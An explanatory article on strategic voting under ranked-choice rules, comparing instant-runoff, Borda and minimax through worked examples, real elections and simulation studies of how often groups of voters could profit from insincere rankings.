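# Strategic voting under ranked-choice rules and the limits of simulations with sincere voters

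## What is ranked-choice voting, and what makes a vote strategic?

In ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates in order of preference instead of marking a single name. In the broad sense, the term covers any rule that picks a winner from these rankings, and the same ballots can elect different candidates under different rules. Voters do not always rank the candidates in the order they truly prefer, because with three or more candidates a false ranking can sometimes bring a better result than an honest one. Researchers often compare voting rules by simulating elections, and the simplest simulations assume that every voter is honest. The reliability of those comparisons depends on how dishonest rankings would change the results, which varies by rule.

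In American news, "ranked-choice voting" usually means instant-runoff voting (IRV). For example, ABC News' *Ranked choice voting explained as voters in 2 states rank congressional picks*, a guide to the November 2026 races in Maine and Alaska, describes the IRV count and calls it ranked choice voting throughout. *Voting Methods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists two more names for the same count, the Hare rule and the alternative vote.

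### Three ways to count a ranking

An IRV count runs in rounds. Officials first count the first choices, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. Ballots that rank none of the remaining candidates leave the count, so the winner's final total can be less than half of everyone who voted.

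The Borda count scores all the candidates at once, without rounds. With *n* candidates, a ballot gives *n* − 1 points to the candidate in first place, *n* − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero for the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Equivalently, a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. If N(X, Y) is the number of voters who rank X above Y, then X's Borda score is the sum of N(X, Y) over all rivals Y. The score therefore adds up the votes X would get in two-way contests against each rival.

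Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count in eighteenth-century France. His opponent, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought that only winning two-way contests between candidates mattered, not the margins. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks A>B>C, a second B>C>A and a third C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

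The minimax rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Each candidate loses once, A by 10 votes, B by 20 and C by 30, so A wins.

These differences matter even when every voter is honest. *Voting Methods* opens with an example of 21 voters and four candidates, in which one candidate has the most first choices, another has the highest Borda score, and a third is the Condorcet winner. Theorists have never settled whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner should win, so there is no neutral standard for calling one rule's results better than another's.

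### Two electorates

Two invented electorates of 100 voters each make the rules easier to compare. In the first, the candidates are L on the left, C in the center and R on the right.

| Voters | True order of preference |
|---|---|
| 39 | L > C > R |
| 12 | C > L > R |
| 13 | C > R > L |
| 36 | R > C > L |

If everyone ranks honestly, the first choices under IRV are 39 for L, 36 for R and 25 for C. C drops out, 12 of its ballots pass to L and 13 to R, and L wins by 51 to 49. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating L by 61 to 39 and R by 64 to 36. Minimax therefore elects C, and so does the Borda count, with 125 points for C, 90 for L and 85 for R.

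Voting theorists call this a center squeeze. A candidate whom majorities prefer to each rival is eliminated early because the rivals on either side take too many of the first choices. All 36 of R's supporters prefer C to L, but IRV never counts their second choices because R survives to the last round. The mathematician Douglas Woodall constructed a similar election. In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, Woodall (1994) described the difference between IRV and Condorcet's principle as philosophical: IRV is meant to keep votes near the tops of the ballots, while Condorcet's principle gives every preference equal weight from the start. Someone who thinks a winner should have a solid base of first choices may not mind C's elimination. Center squeezes occurred in elections in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and in Alaska in 2022.

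The second electorate causes no such trouble.

| Voters | True order of preference |
|---|---|
| 45 | A > B > C |
| 15 | B > A > C |
| 14 | B > C > A |
| 23 | C > B > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

Here the first choices are 45 for A, 29 for B and 26 for C. Under IRV, C drops out, 23 of C's ballots go to B and three go to A, and B wins by 52 to 48. B also beats C head-to-head by 74 to 26, so B is the Condorcet winner and wins under minimax too. B wins under Borda as well, with 126 points to 108 for A and 66 for C.

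In the first case, if some voters changed the IRV winner from L to C by misrepresenting their preferences, 61 of the 100 voters would be happier with the outcome. In the second, a majority prefers B to each of the other candidates, so replacing B with any of them would leave a majority worse off. Strategic voting can therefore make the result better or worse for a majority, and sincere votes do not always produce the best result a rule can give.

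### What counts as strategic

A sincere ballot ranks the candidates in the voter's true order of preference. Strategic voting, or tactical voting, is casting an insincere ballot to get a better result. Conitzer and Walsh give a simple example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, using plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. There are three voters, and ties are broken alphabetically. The first voter will choose *a* and the second will choose *b*. The third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter votes honestly for *c*, all three candidates tie and *a*, this voter's least favorite, wins. The voter can get a better result by voting for *b*, who then wins with two votes. Many Americans who preferred Ralph Nader for president in 2000 voted for Al Gore for the same reason.

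A vote is strategic only if the voter misstates her preferences and does so to affect who wins. Suppose a voter in the first electorate preferred R > C > L early in the campaign, but her ballot reads C > R > L. If she still preferred R but put C first because she feared that L would otherwise win, she voted strategically. If she misread the columns on the ballot, she made an error. If she wanted to punish R's party for a scandal, without any thought of who would be elected, she cast a protest vote. If she came to prefer C in the last week of the campaign, her ballot is sincere. Because the ballot is the same in all four cases, counting strategic voters requires other evidence, such as what voters told a pollster about their preferences.

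Short rankings are also hard to classify as sincere or strategic. A voter who ranks only two candidates may know nothing about the others, or may leave out a third choice for fear of helping that candidate.

Scholars also differ on whether the attempt has to succeed. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) defines strategic voting as securing a preferred outcome through misrepresentation, while Conitzer and Walsh require only that the voter aim at one. This difference matters in debates about how common strategic voting is. Voters can miss a chance to vote strategically, and they can also try it and achieve nothing or make the outcome worse. The number of elections open to strategy is therefore a separate quantity from the number of people who vote strategically.

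### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that under every reasonable voting rule, a voter can sometimes do better by voting insincerely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that accept any ranking a voter might submit, always produce exactly one winner and don't use chance. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, and no single voter dictates the result, then for some set of voters' preferences, one voter does better by casting an insincere ballot.

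Each condition is necessary. With only two possible winners, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Under a dictatorship, the dictator has no reason to lie either, and nobody else's ballot matters. A rule that uses chance can also remove the incentive to lie: if officials drew one ballot at random and elected its first choice, every voter would do best to name a true favorite. Conitzer and Walsh describe a later theorem under which every fully strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that either let at most one ballot affect the result or leave at most two candidates able to win, and few people would choose a government by such a lottery.

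The condition that voters may hold any ranking matters because restricting the rankings can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are on either side of a favorite. If we order the voters by their favorites and elect the middle voter's favorite, nobody gains by lying. The first electorate fits this pattern, and its middle voters favor C. Real electorates may not fit it, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting the ballots that break the pattern would only force those voters to misreport their preferences.

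The proof uses an older result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that with three or more candidates, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can both respect unanimous preferences and order any two candidates based only on how voters order those two, unless one voter dictates the whole ranking. Suppose nobody can manipulate a voting rule, and assume for simplicity that the rule never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. The group ranking places X above Y if X wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order between them unchanged. Because nobody can manipulate the rule, comparing every pair this way produces a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so the ranking must have a dictator, and so must the rule. Gibbard's own version also covers ballots that are not rankings, so asking voters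 for scores or grades does not avoid the problem.

The theorem does not show how often voters could manipulate a particular rule, or how hard it would be. A rule counts as manipulable if even one set of preferences would let one voter gain by voting strategically, whether such cases arise in half of all elections or in one out of a million. The voter in the three-person example also knew how the other two would vote, which voters in a real election do not.

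Even with that knowledge, finding the right false ranking can take a lot of computation. Conitzer and Walsh explain that a simple step-by-step procedure finds a successful ballot, if there is one, for the Borda count and for minimax. For IRV the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows. I would not rely much on this to protect public elections, because they have few candidates. With three candidates, there are only six complete rankings, and a voter who somehow knew all the other ballots could try every one.

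Strategic voting can improve or worsen an election's result, and the theorem doesn't help predict which. Conitzer and Walsh imagine a plurality election in which supporters of a hopeless third candidate switch to one of the two leaders. The winner may well be the candidate who would have won a runoff between those two, which seems to do little harm. But the switch depends only on what voters expect, so a third candidate whom most people like can lose because each of them believes the others won't vote for that candidate.

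### Safeguards against particular kinds of insincerity

No acceptable voting rule removes every incentive for voters to misrepresent their preferences, so theorists study which kinds of misrepresentation a rule makes pointless. Three properties matter most for ranked ballots.

A rule has later-no-harm if adding a lower choice to a ballot can never hurt a candidate already ranked above it. IRV has this property because the count does not reach a second choice until the first has been eliminated. Woodall observes that, for the same reason, a later choice cannot help an earlier one. Supporters of IRV value later-no-harm because it lets voters rank every candidate without fear of hurting their favorite. Dummett called the property "quite unreasonable". He had some reason to object, since ignoring later choices protects a favorite but also led to C's elimination in the first electorate. The Borda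 count and minimax use all the preferences at once, and neither has later-no-harm.

Ranking one's favorite first is safe under a rule if doing so can never give the voter a worse result than ranking someone else first. IRV lacks this property. In the first electorate, R's 36 supporters get L, their last choice, when enough of them could have elected C by ranking C first. The rule's advocates often promise that ranking "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote", as FairVote, the main American group campaigning for the reform, puts it in *Ranked Choice Voting*. This is nearly true for supporters of a minor candidate in a race between two big ones, because their favorite is eliminated early and their ballots transfer at full value. It fails when three candidates are all strong, and the theorem rules it out as a guarantee for every election.

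A rule is monotonic if ranking a candidate higher, while leaving the order of the others alone, can never turn that candidate from a winner into a loser. The Borda count and minimax are monotonic, but IRV is not. Woodall gives an example with 25 voters. Ten rank *a* > *b* > *c*, eight rank *b* > *c* > *a*, and seven rank *c* > *a* > *b*. Candidate *c* drops out and *a* wins by 17 to 8. If two of the eight move *a* from last place to first, the first choices become 12 for *a*, 7 for *c* and 6 for *b*. Now *b* drops out and the remaining *b* ballots all go to *c*, so *a* loses to *c* by 13 to 12 because two voters ranked *a* higher.

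## How can insincere rankings change the result?

A voter can misstate a ranking by moving a candidate up, moving a candidate down, or leaving candidates off. Compromising means ranking a more electable candidate above one's favorite. In a push-over, voters rank a weak candidate high so that their favorite faces that candidate in the final round. Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one's true preference, and truncation means leaving some candidates unranked. Whether any of these strategies works depends on the voting rule, and the counts that follow use the two small invented electorates to show why. In each count, some voters with the same preferences change their ballots, and everyone else votes sincerely unless stated otherwise.

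### Compromising

In the first electorate, IRV eliminates C, who has 25 first choices, and L beats R by 51 to 49. R's 36 supporters, who prefer R > C > L, can elect C instead of L by ranking C first.

Suppose six of R's voters rank C > R > L instead. The first choices become 39 for L, 31 for C and 30 for R. R drops out, the 30 remaining R ballots pass to C, and C wins by 61 to 39. Each switch cuts R's original 11-vote lead over C by two, so six switches are enough to put C ahead, while five would leave R ahead by 31 to 30.

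Compromising does not hurt these voters if too few or too many of them switch. If only three switch, C drops out as before, their ballots return to R, and L still wins 51 to 49. If all 36 switch, C has 61 first choices and wins at once. Slinko and White (*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, 2013) call a strategic vote safe if it cannot leave the voter worse off than an honest vote would, however many like-minded voters do the same. Compromising is safe here by that definition.

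The August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House had the same structure. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reconstructs it from the ballots. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,974 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated and Peltola beat Palin, although voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558 on the ballots. Of Palin's supporters, 34,078 ranked Begich second and Peltola last. If 2,583 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won. He would also have won if all 34,078 had ranked him first.

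In both cases compromising would elect the Condorcet winner, but it can also defeat one. When three candidates remained in the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,417. Goings was eliminated, and McCarthy, the Condorcet winner, won. But more than 27,000 of Bunney's supporters preferred Goings to McCarthy, and Graham-Squire and McCune show that they could have elected Goings if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked Goings first. McCarthy would then have finished third. If more had switched, Bunney would have finished third and McCarthy would have beaten Goings in the final, the same result as with honest ballots.

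Compromising under IRV makes sense when a voter's favorite would lose the final round but another acceptable candidate would win it. The Tally Room (2022), an Australian election blog, found this pattern in safe Liberal seats with a centrist independent. In Warringah in 2019, the Liberal candidate got 42.8% in the final round against an independent but would have got 52.1% against Labor. In a seat like that, a Labor supporter who wants the Liberal to lose needs the independent to reach the final round. Nobody had to compromise in Warringah itself, because the independent was far ahead of Labor. Where Labor and the Greens compete for second place, voters usually have no such reason to compromise, because each party's ballots flow strongly to the other and either could win the final round.

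Under minimax, compromising fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives a short proof. Voters who prefer some candidate X to the Condorcet winner W already rank X above W, so moving X to the top adds nothing to X's total against W. The move doesn't affect W's other contests either, so W still beats every rival. Without a Condorcet winner, compromising can change the result. Some majority then prefers another candidate to the winner, and if all its members rank that candidate first, that candidate wins under both minimax and IRV.

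### Push-over

In the second electorate, B beats A in the final round of the IRV count, but A would beat C by 60 to 40. A's 45 supporters, who prefer A > B > C, would therefore like C to reach the final round instead of B. They can make this happen if some of them rank C > A > B. The table shows the results as more of them do so.

| A supporters who rank C first | First choices (A, B, C) | Drops out | Final round |
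|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45, 29, 26 | C | B beats A, 52 to 48 |
| 4 | 41, 29, 30 | B | A beats C, 56 to 44 |
| 9 | 36, 29, 35 | B | A beats C, 51 to 49 |
| 10 | 35, 29, 36 | B | A and C tie, 50 to 50 |
| 11 | 34, 29, 37 | B | C beats A, 51 to 49 |
| 17 | 28, 29, 43 | A | B beats C, 57 to 43 |
| 25 | 20, 29, 51 | none | C has a majority at once |

If three of A's supporters lend C their votes by ranking C first, C only ties B for last place. With four to nine lent votes, the tactic works, because B is eliminated and A beats C in the final. But the lent votes stay with C in the final, so each one moves a vote from A to C. With ten, A and C tie, and with 11 to 15, C wins, even though C is the last choice of A's supporters. With 16, A and B tie for last place. With 17 to 23, A is eliminated and B wins after all. With 24, B and C tie in the final, and with 25 or more, C wins.

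The tactic is possible only because B, the Condorcet winner, has just 29 of the 100 first choices. Green-Armytage proves that if more than a third of voters rank a Condorcet winner first, IRV elects that candidate and no group can profitably change the result. Such a candidate cannot finish last among three or more, and their own supporters have no reason to defect, so the candidate reaches the final round and wins.

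Push-over exploits monotonicity failure. In Woodall's example, a winner lost after rising on some ballots. *The Australian Vote* (2025) also describes the reverse, in which a loser wins after falling on some ballots, and A's supporters exploit that form. They move C above both A and B. Moving C above B has no effect by itself, because A stays in the count to the end and the count never reaches the lower choices on A's ballots. A wins because these voters move A from first place to second. The same ballots also illustrate the first form. If four voters sincerely preferred C > A > B, A would win, but if those four came to like A best, A would lose.

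*The Frome Australia IRV by-election of 17 January 2009* (Smith, 2011) analyses a contest for a seat in South Australia's parliament in which a small number of insincere rankings could have changed the winner. With three candidates left, the Liberal had 8,215 votes, an independent 5,562 and Labor 5,532. Labor was eliminated and the independent won. A separate official count showed that the Liberal would have beaten Labor by 9,976 to 9,333. So if between 31 and 321 Liberal supporters who preferred Labor to the independent had ranked Labor first, the independent would have been eliminated instead and the Liberal would have won.

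An insincere ranking may change the result only if the number of voters who use it falls within a narrow range. In a 2020 race for the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, Engardio lost the final to Melgar. Graham-Squire and McCune found that he would have won if 800 of his supporters had ranked Nguyen, who finished third, first. According to their published ballot counts, his margin over Nguyen would then have been six votes. The tactic works for any number of supporters from 798 to 802 but for no other number near that range, although more than 36,000 ballots were still in the count at that stage.

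Andrew Norton publicly recommended a push-over in the blog post *Why Labor voters in Melbourne need to vote Liberal* (2010), which appeared the week of an Australian federal election. Norton expected Labor to lose the seat of Melbourne if the Liberals finished third, because about 85% of Liberal ballots there had flowed to the Greens in 2007. If the Greens finished third instead, Norton expected their ballots to go overwhelmingly to Labor, which would then beat the Liberals easily. So the post suggested that a couple of thousand Labor supporters rank the Liberals first and Labor second. One reader called the idea abhorrent, while others thought it perfectly logical. After the election, Norton conceded that it would not have worked, because the Greens had finished far ahead of the Liberals on first choices.

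### Burying

A's supporters have a different option under rules that use the whole ranking from the start. They can keep A first and move B, the strongest rival, from second place to last, so their ballots read A > C > B. This weakens B against C without directly helping A.

| A supporters who bury B | B against C | Minimax winner | Borda points (A, B, C) | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B leads 74 to 26 | B | 108, 126, 66 | B |
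| 19 | B leads 55 to 45 | B | 108, 107, 85 | A |
| 27 | C leads 53 to 47 | A | 108, 99, 93 | A |
| 42 | C leads 68 to 32 | A | 108, 84, 108 | A and C tie |
| 45 | C leads 71 to 29 | A | 108, 81, 111 | C |

B sincerely beats both rivals, and A's supporters cannot change A's 52 to 48 loss to B. To elect A under minimax, the buriers must therefore make B lose to C by more than four votes. With 25 buriers, C beats B by 51 to 49, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner on the ballots, but B still wins because its two-vote defeat is smaller than A's four-vote defeat. With 26, the two defeats are equal. With 27, B loses to C by six votes and C loses to A by 20, so A has the smallest defeat and wins. Any larger number of buriers also works, because C still loses to A by 20 votes.

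The Borda count has no such protection against too many voters burying B. Each burier takes a point from B and gives it to C, while A stays at 108. With 18 buriers, B ties A, and with 19, A wins. But C gains at the same rate, ties A at 42 buriers, and wins with 43 or more, so if all 45 of A's supporters bury B, they elect the candidate they like least.

Burying B has no effect under IRV. Suppose all 45 of A's supporters rank A > C > B. The first choices are still 45, 29 and 26, so C is still eliminated and B still wins by 52 to 48. The second choices of A's supporters would count only if A were eliminated, and A reaches the final round. More generally, voters who prefer A to B cannot hurt B by ranking B lower, because their ballots could reach B only after every candidate ranked above B had been eliminated. Green-Armytage uses this argument to show that IRV is immune to burying.

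Where burying does succeed, it replaces B, the Condorcet winner, with a candidate whom 52 of the 100 voters like less.

### When burying backfires

Honest ballots in the first electorate elect C under both minimax and Borda. L's 39 supporters, who prefer L > C > R, might be tempted to try the same tactic and rank C last, but that would hurt C and help R, their last choice.

Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. On honest ballots, C beats R by 64 to 36. If 15 of L's supporters bury C by ranking it below R, R beats C by 51 to 49. L also beats R by 51 to 49, and C beats L by 61 to 39. The worst defeats of C and R are then by 2 votes each and L's is by 22, so C and R tie. With 16 or more buriers, C's defeat is larger than R's and R wins. L cannot win however many of its supporters bury C, because they can neither shrink L's defeat by C nor enlarge R's defeat by L.

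Burial has the same result under the Borda count. C starts with 125 points, L with 90 and R with 85. After 20 burials, C and R tie at 105, and with 21 or more, R wins. It would take 36 burials to bring C below L's 90 points, and by then R would have 121.

Under minimax with three candidates, burying a rival can elect the buriers' favorite only if the favorite loses to that rival by a smaller margin than it beats the remaining candidate. A meets this condition in the second electorate, losing narrowly to the rival and beating the remaining candidate by 20 votes. Here L loses to C by 22 votes and beats R by only 2, so if L's supporters buried C, they would elect R, their last choice, instead of C, their second.

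### Truncation

Truncation is the easiest of the tactics, since the voter just leaves some candidates unranked. IRV satisfies later-no-harm, which means that ranking additional candidates can't hurt those ranked higher. Even so, people sometimes rank only one candidate under IRV because they fear that a second choice will count against their first. Lieberman and Jones (2026) prove in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* that the single transferable vote, the version of IRV for filling several seats, also satisfies later-no-harm.

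Truncation can hurt the voter, however. Suppose six of R's supporters in the first electorate compromise under IRV by ranking C first, while the other 30 rank only R. R is eliminated as planned, but the 30 ballots leave the count instead of passing to C. L beats C by 39 to 31, so R's supporters again get their last choice. With three candidates, the only effect a short ballot can have under IRV is to take a vote away from the voter's second choice in a final against the third.

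With four candidates, ranking fewer of them can occasionally get voters a better result, though it never helps their favorite. Suppose 12 of R's 36 supporters prefer a hopeless fourth candidate, D, and rank D > R > C > L. D drops out first and the 12 ballots go to R. C then drops out, with 25 votes to R's 36, and L wins as before. If the 12 had ranked only D, their ballots would not have counted after D dropped out. R would then have dropped out, with 24 votes to C's 25, and C would have beaten L by 49 to 39, a result the 12 prefer. Six of them could also have elected C by voting D > C > R > L while the other six voted sincerely.

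An extreme form of this is the no-show paradox, in which voters get a better result by staying home. If between 12 and 21 of R's supporters in the original first electorate don't vote, R finishes third and C beats L. Graham-Squire and McCune found the paradox in the Alaska election, where Begich would have won if 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had abstained. Staying home is less effective than compromising because it removes a vote from the favorite without giving one to the alternative, and too many abstentions let L win again.

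Under the Borda count, the effect of a short ballot depends on how many points the unranked candidates get. Lieberman and Jones compare two conventions. Under the first, unranked candidates get nothing, so an A supporter who ranks only A takes a point from B without giving one to C. In the second electorate, 19 such ballots elect A, as with burying, but there is no longer an upper limit on how many supporters can use the tactic successfully. If all 45 do, A has 108 points, B 81 and C 66. Under the second convention, each unranked candidate is scored as if it came next on the ballot. B and C both get one point, so B stays at 126 and truncation achieves nothing. Burying still works, since a voter who fills in the whole ballot can give B zero. Green-Armytage uses a compromise in which the unranked candidates share the leftover points equally. Under that rule, 37 of A's 45 supporters must truncate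 to bring B down to 107.5 points and elect A.

Truncation is weaker than burying under minimax, because it removes votes for B over C without adding any for C over B. Even if all 45 of A's supporters rank A alone, B still beats C by 29 to 26 among the other voters and wins. Truncation could succeed in a slightly different electorate. If four of the B > C > A voters instead preferred C > B > A, C would lead B by 30 to 25 among the other voters. If all 45 of A's supporters then truncated, B would lose by five votes and A by four, so A would win. This works only if officials measure a defeat by its margin. If they count the voters on the winning side instead, B's loss counts as only 30 and B wins.

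### What the tactics require

The number of voters needed depends on the gap they have to close. Compromising and push-over have to close the gap between the bottom two candidates in an IRV round, which can be tiny even in a large electorate and was 30 votes in Frome. Burying under minimax has to reverse a head-to-head result, and B's 48-vote lead over C is why burying takes 27 of A's 45 supporters.

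Compromising requires the least information. R's supporters have to know that R would probably lose to L, that C would probably beat L, and that C is close enough to overtake R. They might learn this from rough polls. For a push-over, A's supporters need to know quite precisely how many first choices B and C will get, and how B's ballots would divide between A and C. Voters who bury a rival need to know all three head-to-head results, including the one between that rival and the candidate they plan to promote.

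Coordination is hard even among voters with identical preferences. Slinko and White illustrate this with a Borda election among four people. Two prefer *a* > *b* > *c*, one prefers *b* > *c* > *a* and one prefers *c* > *b* > *a*. Honest ballots give *b* five points, *a* four and *c* three. Either of the first two voters can elect *a* by burying *b* in last place, which leaves all three candidates tied at four points, because ties are broken alphabetically. But if both bury *b*, each expecting the other to vote honestly, their last choice, *c*, wins with five points.

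Slinko and White call this overshooting, and it also happens in larger groups. In their example with 94 voters, burying helps if four to eight of 17 like-minded voters do it, but elects their last choice if ten or more do. Too few strategic votes can also backfire. In another of their Borda elections, with 41 voters and five candidates, two to six strategic ballots elect the strategists' last choice, while eight or more elect their second choice instead of their third. Still, Slinko and White prove that under any rule covered by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a single voter can in some situations gain by a safe strategic vote.

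A party could solve part of the coordination problem by giving its supporters instructions. If the second electorate were a thousand times larger, a push-over would need between 3,001 and 9,999 of A's 45,000 supporters to rank C first. If the party asked those born on a Tuesday to do this, and they all complied, about 6,400 would switch. But many would forget or refuse, and the other side would hear about the instructions too.

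The tactics also differ in what voters risk. A compromiser's main risk is giving up a favorite who could have won. If two of the voters who prefer C > L > R had preferred R to L instead, R would have won the honest IRV count by 51 to 49, and the six compromisers would have elected their second choice instead of their first. Voters who try a push-over, or bury a candidate under the Borda count, risk electing their last choice.

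Even under minimax, where A's supporters can safely bury B as long as everyone else is honest, the tactic can backfire if B's supporters expect it. Suppose 27 or more of A's supporters bury B, and nine of the 15 voters who prefer B > A > C bury A in return. A's lead over C shrinks to 51 to 49, so C has the smallest defeat of the three and wins, although 60 of the 100 voters consider C the worst candidate.

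## How often could a group of voters profit from insincere rankings?

Groups of voters can gain from insincere rankings only in some elections, and the share of such elections varies greatly between voting rules. Researchers estimate this share by collecting or simulating many elections and checking whether some group could have gained in each. An election is coalitionally manipulable under a rule if voters who all prefer another candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together, while everyone else votes sincerely. A rule's manipulation rate is the share of elections that are manipulable in this way or, in a model that generates elections at random, the probability that an election is manipulable.

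Researchers study groups because a single ballot rarely decides a large election, so the share of elections in which one voter could gain from an insincere ranking would be close to zero under almost any rule. The group can be of any size, and its members can cast different ballots.

Voters could manipulate IRV in both of the invented electorates, by compromising in the first and by a push-over in the second. They could manipulate minimax and the Borda count only in the second, because in the first neither L's supporters nor R's could elect their own favorite with any combination of ballots. Which rule has the lower manipulation rate therefore depends on what kinds of electorate are common.

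### Eight rules compared

Green-Armytage estimated manipulation rates for eight rules, using electorates from three sources. The first was a spatial model, in which voters and candidates are scattered at random in a space of opinions and voters prefer the nearest candidates. The second was impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. The third was the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage took the ratings from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008 and treated every possible set of three to six politicians from the same year as an imaginary contest. This produced 931 contests with three candidates and 1,898 with five.

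For each election, a program found the sincere winner and then checked, for every losing candidate, whether the voters who preferred that candidate to the winner could have elected that candidate. Under plurality the check is easy, because those voters can do no better than all vote for the candidate. Under IRV the program had to go through every order of elimination that would end in the candidate's victory and see whether the group had enough votes to produce it, keeping track of votes the group had already committed in earlier rounds.

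The table shows the percentage of elections that some group could manipulate. The simulated elections have 99 voters, and the spatial ones have four dimensions of opinion. In a runoff, the two candidates with the most first choices meet in a second round. Coombs' rule works like IRV but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Approval voting lets voters approve as many candidates as they like, and range voting lets them give each candidate a score.

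| Rule | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 5 candidates | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 5 candidates | Impartial culture, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 3.1 | 11.8 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 47.0 |
| Runoff | 3.2 | 21.9 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 92.4 |
| Minimax | 19.8 | 40.9 | 28.0 | 50.6 | 99.5 |
| Plurality | 21.2 | 59.5 | 28.9 | 62.3 | 100 |
| Approval | 47.2 | 78.3 | 57.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| Coombs | 39.7 | 80.7 | 65.7 | 98.0 | 100 |
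| Borda | 44.9 | 83.4 | 55.3 | 88.5 | 100 |
| Range | 46.9 | 84.3 | 58.7 | 89.1 | 100 |

IRV is the least vulnerable to strategic voting, or nearly so, in every column. Minimax is much more vulnerable, mostly because of burying. In the spatial elections with three candidates, burying could change the winner in 14.8% of cases under minimax and 29.4% under Borda, but never under IRV. Compromising could change the winner in 1.8% of cases under IRV, 0.3% under minimax and 20.2% under plurality. On these figures, a reformer who mainly wants voters to feel safe ranking their favorite first would prefer minimax, even though its overall rate of vulnerability is six times IRV's.

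The opportunities under IRV are also harder to use. Green-Armytage tested a simple strategy in which everyone who prefers a particular candidate to the winner ranks that candidate first and the winner last. Under every rule except IRV and the runoff, this strategy worked in more than 90% of the manipulable elections. Under IRV, it worked in 64% of the manipulable elections in the spatial model and 60% of those in the survey contests, perhaps because many of the rest can be manipulated only with a push-over strategy.

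IRV's advantage shrinks as the number of candidates grows. In the spatial model, the simple strategy alone could change the IRV winner in 21% of elections with 10 candidates, 50% with 20 and 72% with 30. The figures for minimax were 59%, 71% and 76%.

The number of dimensions matters even more. When candidates and voters all lie on a single line, IRV is manipulable in 17.1% of three-candidate elections and minimax in 15.3%. With five candidates, the rates are nearly equal, at 58.5% and 58.4%. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which covered 22 voting systems, likewise found that IRV and its variants were generally the most resistant, but that this seemed not to hold when preferences were single-peaked, as they are when voters and candidates lie on a line. The center squeeze is a likely reason, since rivals are more likely to surround a popular candidate on a line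 than in a space with many dimensions. IRV would have little or no advantage over minimax in an electorate that divides mainly between left and right.

The survey contests look much more like the spatial model with four dimensions, but they are weak evidence about how often center squeezes occur. Most of the politicians were prominent Democrats or Republicans, few of them had run against each other, and the same people appear in many of the contests.

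### A bloc of voters who agree

These simulations don't explain why IRV usually does so well. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, looked for the reason in a much simpler model. A share θ of the voters hold one common ranking of the *m* candidates, with candidate 1 at the top, and the rest rank the candidates at random. At θ = 0 this is impartial culture, and at θ = 1 everyone agrees. Durand studied how large θ must be before no group of voters can profit from replacing candidate 1 as the winner by ranking insincerely.

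Plurality is the easiest case. Candidate 1 gets the votes of the whole bloc and of one in *m* of the random voters, or θ + (1 − θ)/*m* in all. Nobody in the bloc wants to replace candidate 1, but half of the random voters prefer any given rival. The would-be manipulators therefore make up (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for the rival, they succeed when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*.

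Multiplying both sides by 2*m* gives *m*(1 − θ) > 2*m*θ + 2(1 − θ), and collecting terms gives θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2). With four candidates, the threshold is 1/5. At that point the bloc is 20% of the electorate, and candidate 1 also gets a quarter of the other 80%, for a total of 40%. This equals the share of voters who prefer any one rival.

In a small electorate, the actual shares can differ widely from these averages by chance. As the electorate grows, the shares get closer to the averages, so the manipulation rate approaches 100% when θ is below the threshold and zero when it is above. Durand compares this sudden change to a phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetism above a certain temperature.

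*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) works out the thresholds for the other standard ranked rules. A lower threshold means a smaller bloc can protect candidate 1. Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, which all elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, have the same threshold.

| Rule | Threshold for θ | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 10 candidates |
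|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Runoff | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0 | 6% | 15% |
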